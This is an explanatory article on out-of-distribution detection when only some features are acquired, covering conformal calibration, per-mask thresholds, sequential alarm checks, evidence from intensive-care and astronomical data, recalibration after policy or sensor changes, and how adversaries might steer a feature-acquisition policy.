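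In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits, the training outliers were Latin letters, and the test outliers were characters from the Devanagari script. The second version separated digits from Devanagari much more clearly than either ordinary training or an extra "background" class. However, all three sets contain handwritten characters, so the training outliers resembled the test outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that outlier training doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the network still learns to be unsure about chosen examples rather than to recognise a different distribution.

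The first version leaves the loss for known inputs unchanged but trains the same network for both goals, so accuracy could fall. Krumpl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang, Vaze and Han that found a negative correlation between accuracy and detection on large benchmarks with outlier training, but they add that the study covered a narrow set of models. It is therefore weak evidence that detection generally lowers accuracy, though it is a reason to report accuracy before and after adding outliers.

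### What remains untested with missing features

Every detector in these experiments had the whole image, so the experiments could not measure the accuracy lost by acquiring only some of the features. The losses they found come from information that a network discards after receiving the input.

The losses from MixUp and CutMix might not affect PO-MSMA, since it learns from the pixels with its own network and doesn't use the classifier's representation. They are more likely to matter for a system that uses the confidence of a partial-input classifier as its OOD score. Such classifiers train on images with many pixels hidden, which is also a drastic alteration. Nobody seems to have checked whether hiding pixels leaves the representation intact, as AugMix does, or compresses it, as CutMix does.

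Correlations between accuracy and AUROC would also be harder to interpret. Both tend to rise as an agent acquires more features, so pooling results from different budgets could produce a strong positive correlation even if raising one lowered the other at every fixed budget. A fair test would fix the budget, vary the weight on the detection reward, and plot an OSCR curve for each weight. It would also apply the same masks to classifiers trained with different recipes, to separate the effect of training from that of the features.

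## Can the alarm be trusted in use?

Unlike AUROC, an alarm needs a threshold, and a hospital has to choose it before knowing what its OOD patients will look like. It can do this using only ID patients, by leaving some of them out of the detector's training, scoring them afterwards, and picking a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 5%. Reusing the training patients would usually put the threshold too low, because detectors tend to give lower scores to inputs they were trained on than to new ones from the same distribution.

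### Ranking a new score among old ones

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version of this procedure that comes with a guarantee. The patients set aside form the calibration set, and a new patient's conformal p-value is a rank among them:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Here n is the size of the calibration set. If 3 of 99 calibration patients score at least as high as the new patient, p is 4/100, or 0.04. A hospital that flags everyone with a p-value of 0.05 or less would raise an alarm. (Bates and colleagues count low scores instead, because low scores mark outliers in their paper.)

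A new ID patient is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any detector, as long as the calibration patients and the new ID patients come from the same distribution and get their tests in the same way. The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that outputs random numbers also satisfies it, but catches only about 5% of OOD patients. With fewer than 19 calibration patients, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05, so the alarm can never sound.

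The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, and each hospital has only one. For a target rate α, a hospital's actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of calibration patients and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 calibration patients and a target of 10%, about one hospital in 18 would have a rate above 15%. With 1,600 patients, even a rate above 12% is very unlikely. The rate varies more relative to the target when the target is small. At a target of 1%, about 3% of hospitals would exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 patients.

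Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of hospitals, such as 90%, at every threshold at once. These p-values are larger, so they detect somewhat fewer out-of-distribution patients. With 1,000 calibration patients, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

A hospital with few staff may care more about the share of its alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share in a batch of patients. To keep it below 10% among m patients, the procedure finds the largest k for which k patients have p-values of at most 0.1k/m, and flags those k. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. But with 1,000 calibration patients, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. In a batch of 10,000 patients, the procedure therefore flags either at least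 100 patients or none, so a few OOD patients would go unreported however strange they were. In a batch of 50, it can flag a single patient.

### When the average hides a bad mask

A false-alarm rate that is right for ID patients as a whole can be badly wrong for those with a particular mask. Suppose 90% of ID patients get mask A, with scores that follow N(0, 1), and 10% get mask B, with scores that follow N(2, 1). A shared threshold of about 2.27 gives a 5% false-alarm rate overall, but flags 1% of the patients with mask A and 39% of those with mask B.

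*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) describes the same failure in a related task, producing intervals that contain an unknown number 90% of the time. It proves that conformal intervals reach this rate on average after almost any imputation, whatever caused the missing values. In a simulation with three features, however, the intervals missed the number far more often when the most important feature was absent, and most often when a particular second feature was absent too. Predictions are less certain with some masks than with others, but the standard method applies the same correction to all.

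Zaffran and colleagues delete from the calibration patients' records any features the new patient lacks. The exact version of this method then uses only calibration patients who have every feature the new patient has. The nested version also keeps patients who are missing other features, and tends to give wider intervals than necessary. The researchers tested both versions by predicting platelet levels from seven features in the records of 28,855 trauma patients. Both brought the success rate for each mask closer to 90%, although the comparison left out masks with 200 patients or fewer.

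The proofs assume that values are missing completely at random, but they aren't when an acquisition policy picks the tests. As in the earlier MRI example, the ID patients who get a test can differ from those who don't, so deleting features from random patients gives the wrong comparison group. If the hospital has complete ID records, it can run its policy on each calibration patient and compare the new patient only with those who end up with the same mask. This restores the guarantee for each mask but leaves fewer calibration patients per mask.

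An alarm at 5% needs at least 19 calibration patients for each mask. If all 2,024 ways of choosing 3 tests out of 24 occurred equally often, that would take more than 38,000 patients. A fixed policy may produce far fewer masks. For example, if every test comes back either normal or abnormal, everyone starts with the same test, the first result determines which of two tests comes second, and the first two results determine which of at most four tests comes third, so there are at most four masks.

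Later work relaxes the assumption about missing values. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves validity for each mask only when values are missing completely at random, but validity also held in its simulations when they were not. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) reweights the calibration data to get a guarantee, under suitable conditions, when missingness depends on the values. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) offers a choice of guarantees, because requiring exact validity for every possible mask can make intervals too wide to be useful. One version is exact for every mask that occurs in the calibration set. A weaker version is exact for each missing feature separately, so its guarantee would apply to all patients without an MRI as one group.

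All of these methods predict a label. For OOD detection, the threshold should depend on the mask alone, whereas the threshold in *Beyond Imputation* also depends on the observed values. An OOD score is computed from those same values, so a flexible threshold could rise along with the score for a patient with strange results and suppress the alarm.

### Checking after every new feature

PO-MSMA can score a patient after each test, so it might raise an alarm before the hospital orders an expensive scan. But every check is another chance of a false alarm. If 20 checks were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Li and colleagues avoided this by computing the OOD score only once, after the agent had acquired its last pixel.

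The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% among the checks, so each of 20 checks raises an alarm only at a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The total chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however the checks depend on one another. The hospital needs at least 399 calibration patients to reach such a low p-value. Each check also detects fewer OOD patients. If ID scores follow N(0, 1) and OOD scores follow N(2, 1), the detection rate of a single check falls from 64% to 21%. A hospital that trusts its final score most could divide the 5% unevenly, with 4% for that score and 1% shared among the earlier checks.

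Successive checks on one patient are strongly dependent, because the tenth score uses the same features as the ninth plus one more. Dividing the allowed false-alarm rate equally among the checks is therefore stricter than necessary. Suppose each result of an ID patient independently follows N(0, 1), and the detector adds up the results so far and divides by the standard deviation of the sum. An alarm beyond ±1.96 has a 5% false-alarm rate at each check. Over 20 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%, compared with 64% if the checks were independent. Limits of ±2.67 reduce this chance to 5%, while equal division would require ±3.02.

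The hospital can use this dependence without knowing its form. It runs the policy on each calibration patient and scores the patient after every test. It can then use other held-out patients to convert each score to a percentile for that step, which puts the steps on a common scale. It records each patient's most extreme score and sets a single threshold that only 5% of these scores exceed. The alarm may sound at any step, but on average at most about 5% of ID patients will ever set it off.

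Statisticians also have sequential tests for data that arrive bit by bit. One of them starts a running likelihood ratio at 1 and multiplies it after each result by q(x_i | x_o)/p(x_i | x_o), where p and q are the ID and OOD densities of the new result given the earlier ones. The alarm sounds if the running ratio reaches 20. For an ID patient, the expected value of the running ratio is never more than 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. If three results have ratios of 4, 0.5 and 12, the running ratio goes from 4 to 2 to 24, and the alarm sounds after the third.

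This works for any number of checks and any deployable policy, and the conditional densities account for the dependence between features. The hospital does not know the OOD distribution, so it has to guess q. A poor guess makes the test miss more OOD patients but does not add false alarms. A poor estimate of p can break the guarantee, so the conformal method is safer when the generative model may be inaccurate. Bates and colleagues mention conformal tests for streaming data, but those monitor a sequence of inputs rather than the features of one input.

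### Evidence from hospital tables

Early results on hospital records were poor. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested a range of uncertainty methods on clinically relevant groups of unfamiliar patients, and almost none gave convincing results. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) responded in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* with a series of tests for choosing a detector for a specific medical dataset, instead of relying on the detector's general reputation.

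Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, ran a larger comparison on two databases of intensive-care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV. They tested 7 detectors that model the ID data and 17 that work on top of a classifier. The table gives AUROC in percent for two of the detectors that model the ID data: an autoencoder, which flags inputs it reconstructs badly, and a normalizing flow, which flags inputs it assigns a low density.

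| ID patients | OOD patients | Autoencoder | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.8 | 87.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, first admitted to the cardiac and vascular unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 79.4 | 31.8 |
| eICU, Caucasian | eICU, other ethnic groups | 55.1 | 61.1 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, younger | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, younger | 56.8 | 51.6 |

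Several detectors distinguished the two databases almost perfectly, but none did much better than chance on age. The flow's AUROC of 31.8% means that it usually assigned higher likelihood to patients from unfamiliar units than to ID patients, so the problem Nalisnick and colleagues found with images can also occur in tabular hospital data. An AUROC near 50% for age is not necessarily dangerous, but it would do harm if the classifier made more mistakes on younger patients, because the detector could not pick them out.

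The benchmark does not show how well detection works when tests are missing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose variables that hospitals record for most patients, then removed patients who still had missing values. Their inputs also include the number of times staff recorded each measurement. The near-perfect separation of the databases may therefore partly reflect recording habits, just as a mask showing which tests were done can reveal a doctor's suspicion. As of December 2026, no published study seems to plot OOD detection on hospital tables against the number of tests observed.

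### Evidence from the first part of a time series

Astronomers have come closer to this kind of experiment. A light curve records an object's brightness over time, and every telescope visit adds a point, so a real-time detector has to judge an incomplete curve. *Real-Time Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Transient Surveys* (2021) noted that many detectors that work on complete light curves are hard to use on incomplete ones. Its method predicts the next brightness values from the earlier ones and treats large errors as a sign of an anomaly.

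*Anomaly Detection to identify Transients in LSST Time Series Data* (Crispim Romao, Croon and Godines, 2025) used simulated observations by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory to test an isolation forest trained on stars of constant brightness. On complete two-year light curves, the forest flagged 2% of constant stars, 71% of RR Lyrae stars, which pulsate, and about 45% of microlensing events, in which a passing object briefly makes a star look brighter. Some of the missed events left no trace in the data because the brightening happened between observations.

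They then fed in the curves one visit at a time. The detector often flagged constant stars until it had about 20 visits, when it could rule them out with confidence, and it needed about 30 to recognise real events reliably. Part of this delay may come from using the same threshold for any number of visits. Crispim Romao and colleagues report that the scores of constant and pulsating stars separated before they stabilised, so a threshold set for each number of visits might give reliable alarms sooner.

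*A Classifier-Based Approach to Multi-Class Anomaly Detection for Astronomical Transients* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different detector. It used simulated explosions and other short-lived events, training on 12 common classes and treating five rare ones as anomalies. The detector scored each event daily from 30 days before the survey's trigger (roughly the first real detection) to 70 days after it. Typical anomaly scores for common events dropped around the time of the trigger, while those for rare events stayed high. Three rare classes, including kilonovae (explosions from merging neutron stars), stood out soon after the trigger, but others stood out only with much more data.

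In both studies, ordinary objects looked anomalous at first and looked normal only after more observations. Similarly, if a hospital used one threshold from the first test onwards, most of its false alarms could be for patients who had had few tests. Neither study reports AUROC for each amount of data, so we don't know how much each observation improves detection.

Even with complete curves, most of the astronomers' follow-up would have gone to common events. In a realistic mix of 12,040 common events and 54 rare ones, the 2,000 highest scorers included 41 of the rare events, and the remaining 98% or so were common. The detector did worst on calcium-rich transients, which look like ordinary supernovae in the two colour bands that the simulated survey measured. As in the liver-enzyme example, the detector never received the measurement that would identify them, in this case a spectrum showing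 the calcium line.

Live use is further along in astronomy than in hospitals. *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (2026) ran its detectors on real alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California, and obtained 87 candidates of one rank in 25 days. That is three or four a day, few enough for astronomers to look through. This count doesn't show how many unusual objects the system missed.

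### When the acquisition policy changes

If the hospital replaces its acquisition policy, different patients get each test, and the old calibration scores no longer match the new ones.

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings*, by von Kleist and colleagues, examines when old records can predict how a new policy will perform. In its example, a patient arrives with chest pain. The doctor orders a blood test for troponin and, after seeing the result, an invasive scan of the heart's arteries. Under a new policy, the doctor might order the scan for patients who didn't originally have one, and their records can't show what it would have found.

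The answer depends on the assumptions that doctors chose tests using only information in the record and that a test does not change the patient's underlying measurements. If both fail, the old records cannot in general determine the new policy's performance.

If the first assumption holds, the hospital can reweight its records. Suppose doctors ordered the scan for one in five patients with a certain troponin result, and the new policy orders it for all of them. Each of these patients who had the scan counts five times. If doctors never ordered the scan after that result, the hospital has no scanned patients to reweight. Von Kleist and colleagues also show that common shortcuts, such as filling in average values or not letting the policy choose tests missing from the record, give biased estimates.

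They estimate the costs of misdiagnosis and testing, not false alarms, but the same weights could help recalibrate a detector. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on conformal methods for generative design, notes that researchers have extended conformal p-values to calibration data from a shifted distribution. Here, each calibration patient's weight would be the probability that the new policy chooses that patient's tests, divided by the probability that the old policy did. A hospital with complete ID records could avoid the weights by running the new policy on those records and resetting the threshold.

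Alarms also depend on the assumption that tests leave the patient unchanged. The heart scan can cause bleeding or low blood pressure. If a later test detects either one, the scan itself may cause the detector to flag a patient who has an ordinary heart attack.

### When the measuring conditions change

Equipment faults can also make ordinary inputs look abnormal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists causes such as blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mountings, and Fahrenheit readings sent to software designed for Celsius. An alarm is useful in all these cases, but the response should be to repair or update the system rather than to search for a new disease.

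Whether an update is enough depends on how the change affected the data. *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) studies factory inspection, where a detector looks for defects by comparing an image's features with those of stored normal images, called its reference. If the lighting changes, the features may no longer contain the information that separates defects from normal parts, or they may still contain it and only the reference may be out of date.

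Suppose a blood analyser's ID readings follow N(0, 1) and its OOD readings follow N(3, 1). A detector that scores each reading by its distance from a reference value of 0 has an AUROC of 0.97. If the analyser starts to read 2 units low, ID readings centre on −2 and OOD readings on 1, so OOD readings tend to be closer to the reference than ID readings. AUROC falls to 0.25, but moving the reference to −2 restores it to 0.97. If the analyser instead adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to each reading, the best possible AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.83, and changing the reference cannot reverse this loss.

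Cao and colleagues split the loss in AUROC into three parts:

A_s − A_t = (A*_s − A*_t) + (A_ref − A_t) + [(A*_t − A_ref) − (A*_s − A_s)]

Here A_s and A_t are the detector's AUROC before and after the change, and A_ref is its AUROC after updating only the reference. A*_s and A*_t are the highest AUROC that any score computed from the same features could reach before and after the change. The first part is lost information, the second is what updating the reference recovers, and the third is a change in how well the detector uses the information it has.

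We cannot observe the best possible values directly, but the recovered share φ = (A_ref − A_t)/(A_s − A_t) gives an upper bound on the lost information, which is at most (A*_s − A_s) + (1 − φ)(A_s − A_t). Suppose AUROC falls from A_s = 0.95 to A_t = 0.70 and returns to A_ref = 0.93 with a new reference, so that φ = 0.92. Since A*_s cannot exceed 1, the lost information is at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, compared with a total fall in AUROC of 0.25.

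To measure φ, they replaced the reference in simple detectors built on four image networks with one that included 16 normal images from the new conditions. They also added 16 images to the old reference, so that more data alone could not explain a gain. Where a detector had lost at least 5 points of AUROC, the average loss was 20 to 45 points, depending on the network. The median share of the loss recovered was between 0.93 and 0.99, and the share fell below one half in only one of 40 cases. For these changes of lighting, viewpoint and background, the reference was clearly the main problem.

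The result is encouraging for hospitals, but the images were complete, and nobody seems to have tried the split on partial inputs. Someone also has to verify that the new examples are normal, because if they include patients with a new disease, the update will make the detector treat that disease as normal. Sixteen examples may be enough to shift a reference, but they are too few to calibrate a 5% alarm, because the lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/17, or about 0.059.

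A hospital can detect that an analyser has drifted by pooling the evidence from many patients. Fisher's method does this by adding up the logarithms of their p-values. Bates and colleagues show that it needs a correction here, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Without the correction, when there are three times as many new patients as calibration patients, the test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

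### What an adversary can exploit

Someone may also try to defeat the detector on purpose. Li and colleagues warn that their system might not withstand an adversary, who tries to cause a mistake by making a small change to a valid input, because the adversary can easily modify the unobserved features to fool the detector.

As worded, this cannot happen. The policy, the classifier and the detector all use only the observed values and the mask. If an adversary changes only features that the policy never reads, the policy starts with the same feature, sees the same value, makes the same next choice, and continues like this to the end. The prediction and the OOD score are the same as before. (A policy that makes random choices has the same probability of each outcome.)

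A change to features the policy doesn't read is harmful when it changes the correct answer, because the system will keep giving the old one. Suppose a lender's policy checks three of the ten fields in a loan application. An applicant who knows which three can make them look ordinary and put anything in the other seven. If the policy checked all ten fields, they would have to look plausible together.

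An adversary can also steer the policy by changing a feature that it does read. Under the earlier rule for choosing between a biopsy and an MRI, raising the blood value slightly could send the patient to an MRI instead of the biopsy that would have exposed their condition. The mask and the values would then look like those of any other MRI patient, so calibration by mask would not help.

One possible defence is to read some features at random. If two of the lender's seven unread fields contain false entries, reading one more field at random turns up a false entry 29% of the time, and reading two turns up at least one 52% of the time. The lender pays for these extra checks on every application, and the detector can flag a false entry only if it looks unusual. Li and colleagues did not test any attacks and call it an open question whether an acquisition system that resists adversaries can exist.
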